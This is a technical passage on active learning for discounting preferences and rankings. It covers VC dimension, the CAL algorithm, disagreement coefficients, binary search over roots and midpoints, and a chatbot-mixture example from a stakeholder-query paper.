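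Chase and Prasad use this to shatter log₂(T − 1) pairs, rounded down, which is 6 for T = 100. More pairs can be shattered, because each pair can have 99 roots of its own. Nine pairs can have 891 roots in total, and a path through 512 corners has only 511 steps. The path must also change no label more than 99 times. A balanced Gray code meets this condition because it changes every label almost equally often, here about 57 times each, so the dimension is exactly 9.

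Theorem 3.2 also covers quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which has an extra parameter β. The published proof undercounts the patterns at one step. It allows n further patterns for each one that δ alone can produce, but two values of δ that start from the same pattern may differ in the order in which labels flip as β falls. The bound still holds because a complete count is below it. For each pair, the agents who are indifferent lie along a curve in the plane of δ and 1/β. Two such curves cross at most T − 2 times, so n curves divide the plane into at most 1 + n + (T − 2)n(n − 1)/2 regions. For T = 100, this rules out shattering 13 pairs.

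| Number of periods | Any falling weights | Exponential or hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 | at most 7 |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | at most 12 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 13 | at most 17 |

The saving comes from the limited degree of the polynomials that link the parameter to the weights, not simply from having one parameter. If these functions could be arbitrarily irregular, a single parameter could trace a curve through the space of weights that produces every pattern of labels unrestricted weights can. Theorem 3.2 bounds the dimension by roughly the logarithm of the degree, whatever T is. If the weights fell in a straight line, as 1 − δt/T, every label would change at most once as δ varied, and the dimension would be 1 even with a thousand periods. Under exponential discounting, the dimension depends on T only because the weights in later periods are higher powers of δ.

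When T is large, unrestricted weights require many more labels than exponential discounting. With 1,000 periods and ε and η at 0.01, the dimension bound (d − 1)/(32ε) gives a minimum of 3,119 labels for unrestricted weights but only 38 for exponential discounting. The stronger bound for exponential discounting is therefore the 456 labels needed to catch rare pairs. With 100 periods, 456 is the larger bound for both families, because the constant 1/32 makes the dimension bound weak.

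The analyst must also find a discount factor that fits the record. This is slightly harder than with two-period offers, because a single label can leave two separate ranges of possible values. For example, an agent who turns down the first plan in pair A has a δ below 0.25 or above 0.75. Chase and Prasad show that a computer can still find a consistent value in time polynomial in the number of pairs and periods, using Grigoriev and Vorobjov's algorithm for systems of polynomial inequalities.

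### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

An analyst with a stream needs a rule for deciding which labels to request. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed a simple one in 1994, now called CAL after their initials:

1. Begin with every value of the parameter as a candidate.
2. When a pair arrives, check whether all remaining candidates give it the same label. If they do, skip it.
3. If they don't, ask the agent, and discard every candidate that gives the wrong label.
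4. When the budget of labels runs out, report any remaining candidate.

The remaining candidates form the version space, and the pairs on which at least two of them differ form the disagreement region. The true parameter is always among the candidates, so the analyst knows the label of every pair outside this region and skips it. Dasgupta's survey *Two faces of active learning* calls this rule "mellow" because the learner asks about any pair that is at all informative instead of holding out for the best ones.

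For a two-period offer, mellow questioning needs almost as few questions as binary search. Suppose the agent has δ = 0.83 and each pair offers $100 in period 2 or b in period 1, with b spread evenly between $0 and $100. The analyst asks only if b lies between the highest amount the agent has turned down and the lowest she has accepted. After t pairs, the average gap between these amounts is about 2/t of the range, so he asks about the next pair with probability of about 2/t. Adding up these probabilities gives about 13 questions in the first 1,000 pairs and about 18 in the first 10,000. After 1,000 pairs, the remaining candidates for δ span about 0.002 on average. Binary search narrows δ to that width with nine questions.

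How well CAL does in general depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks, which the disagreement coefficient θ measures. The members of the family that differ from the agent's true preference relation on at most a fraction R of pairs form a ball of radius R. Let P(R) be the probability that a random pair lies in this ball's disagreement region. Then θ is the largest value of P(R)/R as R varies. For a fixed batch of pairs, the analyst can count pairs instead of using probabilities, as *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) does to bound the coefficient for decision trees.

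In the two-period example, the ball contains the discount factors within R of 0.83. These discount factors imply different choices for offers within 100R dollars of $83, which make up a fraction 2R of all offers, so the coefficient is 2.

When the disagreement coefficient θ is small, the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, where ε is the target error. Suppose the remaining candidates all have prediction errors of at most R. By the PAC bound, about d/R more pairs are enough to halve R, ignoring logarithmic factors. At most a fraction θR of those pairs fall in the disagreement region, so the analyst asks for only about θd labels. He needs about log₂(1/ε) such rounds to reduce the error to ε, for a total of about θd log(1/ε) labels. Chase and Prasad use the full bound, which is of order θ log(1/ε) × (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/η)).

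Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, estimate the number of labels CAL uses more closely with another quantity, the smallest number of answers that would rule out the same candidates as all the answers so far. In the two-period example this number is at most 2, because only the highest rejected offer and the lowest accepted offer matter. CAL always uses at least as many labels as the largest value this number has reached, and with high probability it exceeds that value by only logarithmic factors.

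### A distribution with a coefficient of 2

The coefficient depends on both the family and the distribution of pairs. Chase and Prasad found it hard to calculate for exponential discounting in general, so they constructed a distribution for which they could calculate it. They draw T − 1 numbers independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, form a polynomial with those numbers as its roots, and offer the agent a pair whose payoff differences are proportional to the polynomial's coefficients. With T = 3 and roots 0.25 and 0.75, this could produce pair A.

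Two agents with discount factors δ and γ give different answers exactly when an odd number of roots lies between δ and γ. If the distance between them is D, each root falls there with probability D, and the probability of an odd number is

(1 − (1 − 2D)^(T−1))/2.

Setting this equal to R gives the distance R₁ = (1 − (1 − 2R)^(1/(T−1)))/2. When T is even and R is below one half, the ball of radius R contains exactly the discount factors within R₁ of the true one. Its disagreement region consists of the pairs with at least one root in that interval. If the interval fits between 0 and 1, its length is 2R₁ and the probability of such a pair is 1 − (1 − 2R₁)^(T−1) = 2R. When R is one half or more, the probability of the disagreement region divided by R can't exceed 2 because no probability exceeds 1. The coefficient is therefore 2.

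An odd T complicates matters because agents at opposite extremes tend to agree. With T = 3 there are two roots, and both nearly always lie between 0.001 and 0.999, so agents with discount factors of 0.001 and 0.999 nearly always give the same answer. If the true δ is within R₁ of 0 or 1, the ball therefore has a second part at the far end of the range. The paper gives the probability of the disagreement region as 1 − 2^(T−1)(1 − 2R), which can't be right because it can be negative. With T = 3 and R = 0.01, it equals −2.92.

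Redoing the step repairs the proof. Suppose δ is within R₁ of 1. The near part of the ball runs from δ − R₁ to 1 and has length 1 − δ + R₁. The far part runs from 0 to δ − 1 + R₁. Their total length is 2R₁. If neither part contains a root, all T − 1 roots lie in the gap between them, and since T − 1 is even, all members of the ball agree. The disagreement region again has probability 1 − (1 − 2R₁)^(T−1) = 2R, and the coefficient is 2.

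With θ = 2 and a VC dimension of about log T, the CAL bound becomes log T × log(1/ε), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors (Theorem 3.5). Passive learning needs on the order of 1/ε labels, so CAL needs exponentially fewer for this distribution, though its bound still grows with T, unlike the bound for binary search.

The distribution is very unlike any record of real choices. A polynomial whose roots are all positive has coefficients of alternating sign, so one plan must pay more in the first year, less in the second, more in the third, and so on. The size of the first-year difference, as a proportion of the last-year difference, is the product of all the roots. With 100 periods this is typically around 10^(−43), so two plans that differ by a dollar in the last year would differ by far less than a cent in the first. Chase and Prasad acknowledge that requiring all the roots to lie between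 0 and 1 is restrictive for three or more periods. Theorem 3.5 establishes that CAL can work well for exponential discounting, but it is little guide to how CAL would perform on pairs from a shop or a survey.

### A distribution that defeats the stream

For some distributions, no rule for choosing among the offered pairs can help. We can build such a distribution with only three periods. Suppose an agent chooses between $161 in period 2 and a plan that pays $64.80 in period 1 and $100 in period 3. An exponential agent takes the $161 only if her discount factor is between 0.80 and 0.81. Similar pairs exist for each of the other 99 intervals of width 0.01 between 0 and 1. Suppose the stream contains only these hundred pairs, all equally likely.

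Apart from borderline cases, each agent chooses the single payment in exactly one of the hundred pairs. If the analyst always predicts the other plan, his prediction error is 0.01. To do better, he has to find the pair where she chooses the single payment, and each refusal rules out only one hundredth of the range. In the worst case, he needs 99 labels. An analyst who may write his own offers can find the right hundredth with 7 questions.

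The disagreement coefficient is large in this difficult case. Agents from different hundredths disagree on exactly two pairs, or 2 percent of the pairs. A ball of radius 0.02 therefore contains every agent, its disagreement region contains every pair, and the coefficient is at least 1/0.02 = 50. With n such pairs, it is at least n/2. Since n is about 1/ε, the coefficient is at least about 1/(2ε), and multiplying it by log(1/ε) gives no useful guarantee.

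This rules out a version of Theorem 3.5 that holds for every distribution, but it doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which concerns one chosen distribution. Letting the analyst see the whole batch of pairs at once wouldn't help. Exponential discounting over three or more periods has what Wang and Dughmi call an infinite star number, so any learner that must choose its questions from a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels in the worst case.

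These hundred pairs are as contrived as the polynomials with 99 roots. An agent with δ = 0.805 values the $161 only about a quarter of a cent, in period-1 money, more than the alternative. If every pair instead offered one payment in one period against one payment in another, each label would change at most once as δ rises, and CAL would work much as it does in the two-period example. An analyst should therefore check what kinds of plans a record of choices contains before relying on either result.

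### What a large pool can replace

Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, identifies conditions under which a learner who chooses questions from a pool needs only slightly more labels than one who writes them. The results concern two classes of points separated by a flat boundary through the origin. Preferences with unrestricted weights fit this setting, because the label of a pair of plans depends only on which side of such a boundary the difference between the plans lies.

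Only the direction of the difference matters, since doubling all the payoffs changes no choice. Sharma requires that every flat surface through the origin have probability zero, and that every small range of directions, taken together with its opposite, have positive probability. A learner with an unlimited pool then needs on the order of T log³T × log(T/(εη)) labels. To approximate a question of its own, the learner looks for a pair in the pool that points in nearly the same direction or nearly the opposite one, and reverses the answer if the direction is opposite. It uses the unlabelled pairs to determine how close the match has to be.

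Both conditions are necessary for a guarantee of this kind. For each one, Sharma constructs a distribution that violates it and on which a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, however many unlabelled pairs are available. Ordinary questionnaires about money now or later break the conditions when T is 3 or more, because a difference with only two non-zero entries lies on a flat surface through the origin. The guarantee then no longer holds for unrestricted weights. This matters less if the analyst knows that the agent discounts exponentially, because each such pair then tests whether δ is above or below a threshold.

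Saving labels also requires more unlabelled pairs. The number Sharma's method needs grows exponentially with T, even when all directions are equally likely. When T is at least 3, a learner who keeps to any limit on unlabelled pairs set in advance will need on the order of 1/ε labels for some of the distributions that meet his conditions. This does not happen with better-behaved distributions, including the Gaussian, for which CAL needs only a fixed number of unlabelled pairs and a number of labels that grows as a power of log(1/ε).

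A single agent may also leave records in several settings, such as a bank and a shop, and the analyst may want to predict her choices well in each. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studies this problem for k distributions, one per setting. With error-free labels, its bound on the number of labels is of order s(d + k) log(1/ε), where d is the dimension and s is the star number. The number of settings is added to the dimension rather than multiplied by it. For exponential discounting over three or more periods, however, the bound is uninformative because s is infinite.

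*Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2026) derives lower bounds on the number of labels a given learning algorithm needs, assuming the best possible selection of examples from the pool. The bounds include a term for the mismatch between the algorithm's built-in assumptions and the task. An analyst who fits exponential discounting to a hyperbolic agent has such a mismatch, and choosing better pairs from the pool would not remove it.

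When no member of the family fits all the answers, active learning saves fewer labels, but recent work shows that it always saves some. If the best member is wrong on a fraction ν of pairs, the number of labels passive learning needs has a leading term of order dν/ε². Dasgupta reports that earlier active methods reduced this to θdν²/ε², so a large disagreement coefficient θ could cancel the gain. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* gives an algorithm whose leading term does not include θ. If the best discount factor mispredicts 5 percent of an agent's choices, that term is about 20 times smaller than the passive one, up to a constant, for any distribution of pairs.

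## Why the number of time periods drops out, and in what sense

Chase and Prasad say the main feature of their binary search is that the number of questions does not depend on T, the number of periods. They contrast this with the bound for CAL, the rule for asking about a stream of random pairs, which grows with log T. The number of questions is independent of T if the analyst wants to know the discount factor. The CAL bound, however, is for predicting the agent's choices, and for that goal binary search also needs an added number of questions that is logarithmic in T.

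### Offers that pay in only two periods

Whether the agent prefers x to y depends on a weighted sum of T differences in payoff. When one plan pays only ρ in period s and the other pays only b in period t, the payoffs differ only in those two periods, so the weights on the other T − 2 periods don't affect her choice. We learn from her answer only whether a single unknown number, the exchange rate r(δ), is above or below b/ρ, which is enough for binary search.

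The answers give the analyst only the exchange rate between periods s and t. Once he has δ, he can use the family of weight functions to calculate all the weights g₁(δ), …, g_T(δ) without asking about the other periods. Suppose he learns from offers in years 1 and 2 that an exponential agent has δ = 0.83. He can infer that $1 million in year 50 is worth about $108 to her in year 1, since 0.83^49 is about 0.000108. If he didn't know the weight functions, he could learn nothing about the other periods from an answer about two of them.

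This inference magnifies errors. If his estimate is 0.84, he overvalues a payment in year 2 by about 1 percent, but he values the million at $195, which is 80 percent too much. For small errors, the proportional error over 49 years is about 49 times the error over one year. To value the million to within about 1 percent, he would have to know δ roughly 49 times more accurately, which takes six more questions because each question halves the error.

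### Parameter error and prediction error

Chase and Prasad compare Proposition 3.6 with the PAC and CAL bounds, but the bounds are not directly comparable, because ε is a parameter error in Proposition 3.6 and a prediction error in the other two.

The distribution in their Theorem 3.5 allows an exact conversion. If the estimate is off by D, the prediction error is the probability that an odd number of a pair's roots lie between the estimate and the truth, which is

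(1 − (1 − 2D)^(T−1))/2.

With T = 100 and D = 0.01, this is about 43 percent, only slightly better than a coin toss. On average, about one of each pair's 99 roots falls in that gap.

To bring the prediction error down to 1 percent, the analyst has to find δ to within about 0.0001. Binary search then takes 13 questions, compared with 6 when δ only has to be found to within 0.01. In general, when the target prediction error ε is small, the error D in δ can be at most about ε/(T − 1), so the search takes about log₂(T/(2ε)) questions.

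No other method can avoid the extra questions. Kulkarni and colleagues' lower bound of log₂ N(ε) questions also applies when prediction error is the measure of distance. Under the distribution above, with T = 100 and ε = 0.01, each ball is a range of discount factors about 0.0002 wide. It takes 4,901 of these to cover the unit interval, so the lower bound is log₂ 4,901, which rounds up to 13 questions.

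Binary search still compares well with the bound for CAL. For the same prediction error, binary search needs on the order of log T + log(1/ε) questions, while the CAL bound is of order log T × log(1/ε), apart from smaller factors.

However, the bound for CAL probably overstates the number of labels it needs on this distribution. When T is large, a discount factor far from the true one gives the wrong label on about half of all pairs, so each label rules out about half of the distant candidates. After roughly log₂ T labels, few candidates remain farther than about 1/T from the truth. Most pairs still in doubt then have a single root among the remaining candidates, and CAL proceeds as it does with two-period offers, using a number of labels proportional to log(1/ε). This rough count suggests that CAL's total is also a sum of a log T term and a log(1/ε) term. Writing one's own questions helps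 much more clearly on distributions like the hundred pairs in the previous section, where choosing from the stream can take 99 labels and binary search takes 7.

### Close parameters and unknown distributions

Chase and Prasad address the gap between the two kinds of error in a remark after their proof. They write that an estimate close to the true parameter misclassifies only a low-probability set of pairs, "due to continuity of measure".

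If two discount factors give different labels on a pair, the pair's polynomial has a root between them or at one of them. As the estimate approaches the true δ, fewer pairs have such a root, and in the limit the only ones left are pairs on which the agent is exactly indifferent. The prediction error therefore tends to zero for any distribution that gives those pairs probability zero.

The remark is therefore correct for any one distribution without such ties, but it gives no rate. An analyst who has found δ to within 0.001 does not know whether his prediction error is 1 percent or 50 percent. No fixed accuracy is good enough for every distribution. Suppose the true δ is 0.83 and his estimate is 0.832. If every pair offers $100 in period 2 or $83.10 in period 1, he will predict that the agent takes the $100, and he will be wrong every time. More questions would bring his estimate closer, but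 unless it is exactly right, there will still be some pair he predicts wrongly.

Wang and Dughmi make the same point about membership queries in general. A learner with no samples from the distribution and no prior knowledge of it cannot guard against a distribution that puts all its probability on points he did not ask about.

Kulkarni and colleagues proved a stronger result for a learner who knows nothing about the distribution but may ask any yes-or-no question, even about the distribution itself. He can guarantee a small prediction error with a fixed number of questions only if the family is finite. For a passive learner, a finite VC dimension is enough, because he also learns something from each random pair about which choices are likely to come up.

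### Searching among the roots

The remedy is to give the analyst a sample of unlabelled pairs, which he does not have to ask the agent about. He uses them only to find out which differences in δ matter for the choices he wants to predict.

The simplest case is a single threshold on a line. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* describes a learner who draws on the order of 1/ε unlabelled points and sorts them. Their hidden labels are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, so binary search finds the switch with about log(1/ε) labels. More generally, Wang and Dughmi state that for any family of finite VC dimension, a learner who can work out all the labels on m random points with on the order of log m membership queries can reach a prediction error of ε with on the order of log(1/ε) queries. Neither paper applies this to discounting, so we derive the number of questions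 here.

The method relies on the fact that an exponential agent's label on a pair can change only at a root of the pair's polynomial, whose coefficients are the differences in payoff.

1. He draws m unlabelled pairs from the distribution.
2. He finds the roots of each pair's polynomial between 0 and 1 and sorts all the roots into one list.
3. He takes the middle root z on the list and offers the agent $100 in period 2 or $100 × z in period 1. If she takes the later payment, δ is at least z, and he discards the roots below z. Otherwise he discards the roots above z.
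4. He repeats this until he knows between which two neighbouring roots δ lies, and reports any value between them.

For example, of the two three-period pairs from the previous section, pair A has roots at 0.25 and 0.75, and pair B has one at 0.5. The analyst first offers $100 in period 2 or $50 in period 1. An agent with δ = 0.83 takes the $100. The analyst then replaces the $50 with $75, and she takes the $100 again. Her discount factor is therefore at least 0.75, which determines her labels on both pairs, although the analyst never asked her about pair A.

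In step 4, no polynomial in the sample changes sign between the two neighbouring roots, so the reported value gives the right label on all m pairs. It remains to show that it also does well on new ones. Let a be the nearest point below δ such that a random pair has a root from a up to δ with probability at least ε. If any of the m pairs has a root in that stretch, the final interval cannot extend below a, and every estimate in it that is below δ has a prediction error of less than ε. The chance that all m pairs miss the stretch is at most (1 − ε)^m. If no such point a exists, estimates below δ are safe anyway. The same argument applies above δ, so the method fails with probability at most 2(1 − ε)^m. This is no more than η if

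m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/η).

The argument leaves aside pairs between which the agent is exactly indifferent, since either label is then acceptable.

T has no effect on the number of unlabelled pairs. It affects only the number of roots, because each polynomial has at most T − 1. The list therefore has at most m(T − 1) roots, which divide the unit interval into at most m(T − 1) + 1 pieces, and the number of questions is at most

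log₂(m(T − 1) + 1),

rounded up. With η fixed, this grows as log(T/ε), for every distribution from which the analyst can draw samples. For ε = η = 0.01, he needs 530 unlabelled pairs. With 100 periods, these have at most 52,470 roots, so 16 questions are enough. A passive learner would need at least 456 labels.

The table compares the two kinds of error, with a target of 0.01 throughout. Finding δ itself to within 0.01 takes 6 questions in every row.

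| Number of periods | Prediction error if δ is off by 0.01, distribution of Theorem 3.5 | Questions for a prediction error of 0.01, same distribution, known in advance | Questions for a prediction error of 0.01, any distribution, 530 unlabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6 | at most 10 |
| 10 | 8% | 9 | at most 13 |
| 100 | 43% | 13 | at most 16 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 16 | at most 20 |

The analyst's ability to write his own offers matters. In one of Dasgupta's examples, a learner who can ask only about sampled points needs on the order of 1/ε labels unless a small proportion τ of points from a second distribution is mixed in. The learner can use those extra points to locate the boundary roughly, then narrow it down with a binary search among the ordinary points. But the learner needs a sample of at least about 1/τ points to find any of the extra ones. Two-period offers serve the same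 purpose as the extra points, and the analyst can write them directly instead of relying on a sample to contain them.

For many real choices, the number of roots is far below T − 1. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign. For example, a person might choose between a smaller pension from age 60 and a larger one from age 65. The first plan pays more for five years and the second pays more from then on, so the differences in payment change sign once and the pair has at most one root, however many years the pensions run. If all the pairs are like this, 530 of them have at most 530 roots, so 10 questions are enough for any T, and T drops out of the prediction problem too. T matters only when the plan that pays more changes many times.

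Searching among roots also removes the need for an upper limit on α in hyperbolic discounting. A sample of m pairs has at most m(T − 1) positive roots in α, and the analyst can test each one with an offer in periods 1 and 2. If the agent's α lies above the largest root, the analyst may never learn whether it is 50 or 5,000, but the difference will seldom affect the choices he has to predict.

For the same reason, this method is a poor way to measure patience. If all the roots in a sample lie below 0.5, an analyst who finds that δ lies above them can predict almost every choice in that setting, but he still doesn't know whether δ is 0.6 or 0.95. His predictions may fail when the agent faces other kinds of offers. If he wants both to estimate δ and to predict choices, he can first repeatedly halve the interval containing δ until it is short enough, then continue searching among the roots that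 remain inside it.

The last questions can involve very small differences in money. If 52,470 roots are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring offers differ by about a fifth of a cent on $100.

### Ranking options on a line

A known structure can also reduce the effect of the number of options. Suppose an analyst wants to learn an agent's complete ranking of n options by asking her to compare any two at a time. If the options are unrelated, all n! rankings are possible, and he needs on the order of n log n comparisons. For 100 options, log₂(100!) is about 524.8, so he needs at least 525 comparisons.

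*Comparison-based Choices* (Ugander, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2017) shows that the number of questions has the same order of growth for an agent who picks from larger menus by position, for example always taking the second-cheapest of four items. The analyst first uses a number of questions proportional to n to find items that the agent never picks. He then fills the menus with these items so that she can pick only between the remaining two, much as a two-period offer sets all the other payoffs to zero.

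The analyst needs fewer comparisons if the options lie on a line and the agent's preferences are single-peaked, meaning she has a favourite and, on either side of it, prefers options closer to it. Someone voting on the size of a budget might have such preferences. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, shows that an analyst can find her full ranking of n options with at most n − 2 + log₂ n comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up, if he knows only their order on the line. He can't do much better, because the order doesn't determine how she compares an option to the left of her favourite with one to the right, and he may need a number of such comparisons proportional to n.

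The large saving requires a stronger assumption, called cardinal single-peakedness. Each option has a known numerical position, the agent has a position of her own, and she prefers options closer to it. So she prefers one option to another exactly when her position is on the first option's side of the midpoint between them. The analyst lists all n(n − 1)/2 midpoints and runs a binary search among them.

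In Conitzer's example, five options lie at 0.02, 0.42, 0.46, 0.78 and 0.92, and the agent is at 0.52. The pairs of options have ten midpoints. The analyst first asks whether she prefers the option at 0.02 or the one at 0.92, whose midpoint is 0.47. She prefers the one at 0.92, so her position is above 0.47. Two more comparisons show that it is below 0.60. No midpoint lies between 0.47 and 0.60, so everyone in that range has the same ranking: 0.46, 0.42, 0.78, 0.92, 0.02. The analyst has found the full ranking with three questions, though he knows her position only roughly.

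Midpoints have the same role here as roots do for discounting, and the number of comparisons again depends on the size of the problem. The number of midpoints grows roughly as n², so the search needs at most 2 log₂ n comparisons, with the logarithm rounded up.

| What the analyst knows about 100 options | Comparisons needed for one agent's full ranking in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Nothing | at least 525 |
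| Their order on a line; preferences are single-peaked | at most 105 |
| Their exact positions; the agent ranks by distance | at most 13 |
| Only roughly where they are; the agent ranks by distance | at least 50 |

The last row corresponds to private weights in the discounting problem. Conitzer proves that if the analyst does not know the options' exact positions, he may need n/2 comparisons for every agent, however many agents he has already questioned. In the proof, the options come in pairs on opposite sides of the agents, near −10 and 10, near −20 and 20, and so on. The analyst knows each position only to within one unit, so he cannot work out which option in a pair is closer to a given agent and has to ask about each pair separately. Even when preferences depend on one hidden number, then, the analyst may need many questions if he does not know how they depend on it.

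As with the discount factor, a less ambitious goal can remove even the logarithm. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025) consider voters who each approve of all the candidates within some interval of a line. Each voter belongs to one of σ groups, and the ends of her interval are drawn at random from her group's known distribution. Finding all the candidates a voter approves of takes on the order of log m questions on average, where m is the number of candidates. Choosing a committee of k members that represents large sets of voters fairly takes only on the order of log(σk) questions per voter on average, regardless of the number of candidates. Fairness here means that if a set of voters is large enough to deserve ℓ seats and all of them approve of some candidate left out, at least ℓ committee members must each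 be approved by someone in the set. The committee always meets this requirement, and only the number of questions depends on chance.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends distance-based ranking from a line to a space of d dimensions. The number of possible rankings of n options then grows as n^(2d) instead of n!, so an analyst needs at least on the order of d log n comparisons. Choosing comparisons one at a time can greatly reduce the number needed. With 100 options on a line, binary search needs 13 comparisons, while an analyst who picks them at random needs at least half of the 4,950 possible ones for an even chance of determining the ranking.

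In two or more dimensions, their method asks only those comparisons whose answers don't follow from earlier ones. It needs on the order of d log n comparisons on average if all possible rankings are equally likely, but many more in the worst case. The options can be arranged in the plane so that the region of agents who share one ranking has n − 1 sides. Each side separates that ranking from another that differs in a single comparison, so the analyst may have to check all n − 1. He can compare only the n given options, as with a fixed pool, and with a second dimension he no longer has a single ordered list of midpoints to search.

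## Several parameters, and families where the search fails

One exchange rate determines one parameter. When an agent's preferences depend on several, the analyst can often still use binary search, provided he can write offers in which every unknown but one drops out. For some families of preferences, no choice of offers makes the search fast.

### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting in two searches

A quasi-hyperbolic agent gives the periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. The analyst first offers her a choice between $100 in period 3 and b in period 2. The penalty β applies to both payments and cancels out, so she is indifferent at b = 100δ, like an exponential agent. He then offers her a choice between $100 in period 2 and b in period 1. The penalty applies only to the later payment, so she is indifferent at b = 100βδ. Dividing the second amount by the first gives β.

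Suppose β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95, and the analyst asks six questions in each search.

| Periods in the offers | Her indifference point | Range left after six answers | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | $95 | $93.75 to $95.31 | $94.53 |
| 1 and 2 | $76 | $75.00 to $76.56 | $75.78 |

He estimates δ as 0.945 and β as 75.78/94.53, or 0.802. An exponential agent would have the same indifference point in both searches, but the two ranges don't overlap, so he also knows she is not an exponential agent.

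Errors in δ carry over into β. If the estimate of βδ is off by e₁ and the estimate δ̂ is off by e₂, the estimate of β is off by exactly

(e₁ − βe₂)/δ̂.

If both searches are accurate to within ε, the error in β is therefore at most 2ε/δ̂. In the example, the answers show that β is between 75.00/95.31 ≈ 0.787 and 76.56/93.75 ≈ 0.817, a range about twice as wide as the one for δ.

Dividing by δ̂ hurts the estimate of β more when the agent is impatient. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, her indifference points are $5 and $4. If the estimate of each point may be off by a dollar, the estimate of β can be anything from 3/6 to 5/4.

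No procedure with a fixed number of questions avoids this if δ can be arbitrarily close to 0. A procedure with k questions can make at most 2^k − 1 different offers. If the plans in an offer pay different amounts in period 1, that difference decides her choice once δ is small enough. If they pay the same amount in period 1, β cancels out. So agents who share a small enough δ give the same answers whatever their β.

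A lower limit on δ solves the problem. If the analyst knows that δ is at least 0.5, they can estimate both parameters to within 0.01 by asking seven questions about periods 2 and 3 and eight about periods 1 and 2. The counting argument for one parameter extends to two. The possible pairs of β and δ fill a rectangle of area 0.5, and each estimate is within 0.01 of both true values only if the true pair lies in a square of side 0.02 around it. A procedure therefore needs at least 1,250 possible estimates, and at least 11 questions to choose among them.

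### One search for each free weight

If no known formula links the weights, the analyst has to search for each one separately. Only their ratios affect the agent's choices, so he can set the weight on period 1 to 1 and search for the other T − 1. Suppose each of these can be any number between 0 and 1. For each later period t, he offers a choice between $100 in period t and b in period 1, and varies b to find the point where the agent is indifferent. With ten periods and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes 9 × 6 = 54 questions, compared with 6 for an exponential agent's discount factor. By the counting argument, no procedure can guarantee this accuracy for all nine weights with fewer than 51 questions.

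Knowing that the weights fall over time helps somewhat. The analyst can start the search for year 6 between the amounts he has found for years 5 and 7. The counting argument then shows only that he needs at least 33 questions.

He should compare each period with period 1 directly. If he compared neighbouring periods instead, he would have to multiply nine ratios to get the weight on period 10, and their errors would compound, as they do when he extrapolates from a discount factor.

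Balcan and colleagues found that a similar number of questions is enough for buyers whose utility is a weighted sum of the amounts of d goods. A seller who sets the prices and the budget can find the weights exactly from on the order of nd purchases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of bits needed to write down a weight. Since n bits correspond to an accuracy of about 2^(−n), n takes the place of log(1/ε). For buyers who need goods in fixed proportions, such as one handle per blade, a constant number of purchases is enough however many goods there are, because each purchase reveals an amount for every good rather than just a yes or no.

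Marketing researchers face the same problem when they ask shoppers to choose between two products with different features. Their standard method is to choose each question so that it cuts the set of possible weights roughly in half, through its centre. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* that nobody had proved that this set shrinks to a point. Successive cuts can be nearly parallel and leave the set long and thin.

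Their method draws the smallest ball around the remaining weights and cuts it through the centre once per dimension, with each cut perpendicular to the others. It then finds the pairs of products that produce those cuts. With three features whose weights add up to 1, there are two free weights, and the ball is a disc. Two perpendicular cuts leave at most a quarter of the disc, which fits inside a disc with about 71 percent of the original radius. Every two questions therefore shrink the radius by at least 29 percent, so the number of questions grows as log(1/ε).

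### Mixtures of AI systems

The same kind of search applies to the people mentioned earlier who can only accept or reject a mixture of options. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2 percent of risky prompts and refuses 12 percent of harmless requests. The lenient version gives harmful replies to 1 percent of risky prompts and refuses 2 percent of harmless requests. The developer can mix them by sending each conversation to a version chosen at random. A safety team that tolerates harmful replies to 0.5 percent of risky prompts will accept any mixture in which the strict version handles at least five eighths of the conversations. A developer who doesn't know the team's limit can find this share by binary search.

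With three versions, the possible mixtures fill a triangle whose corners are the versions on their own. A stakeholder gives each version a score and accepts a mixture if its average score reaches her threshold, so the mixtures she accepts lie on one side of a straight line. LearnHyperplane, an algorithm by Choo and colleagues, finds this boundary for any number of options:

1. Ask her about each option on its own. If she accepts them all, she accepts every mixture, and if she rejects them all, she rejects every mixture. In either case, stop.
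2. Pick a rejected option r. For each accepted option j, search the mixtures of r and j for the turning point, the smallest share of j at which she accepts.
3. Pick an accepted option a with a turning point below 1. For each remaining rejected option k, search the mixtures of k and a in the same way.
4. Compute a coefficient for each option from the turning points. She accepts a mixture exactly when the coefficients, weighted by the options' shares, add up to at least 1.

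If every turning point in step 2 equals 1, the algorithm skips step 3, because she accepts only mixtures made up entirely of accepted options.

Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three options, here called A, B and C. The second stakeholder scores them 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 and has a threshold of 0.7, so of the three she accepts only B. The algorithm takes A as the rejected option r and searches the mixtures of A and B. If B's share of the mixture is α, the average score is 0.2 + 0.8α, which reaches 0.7 at α = 5/8. The algorithm then searches the mixtures of C and B, where the average reaches 0.7 when B's share is 2/5.

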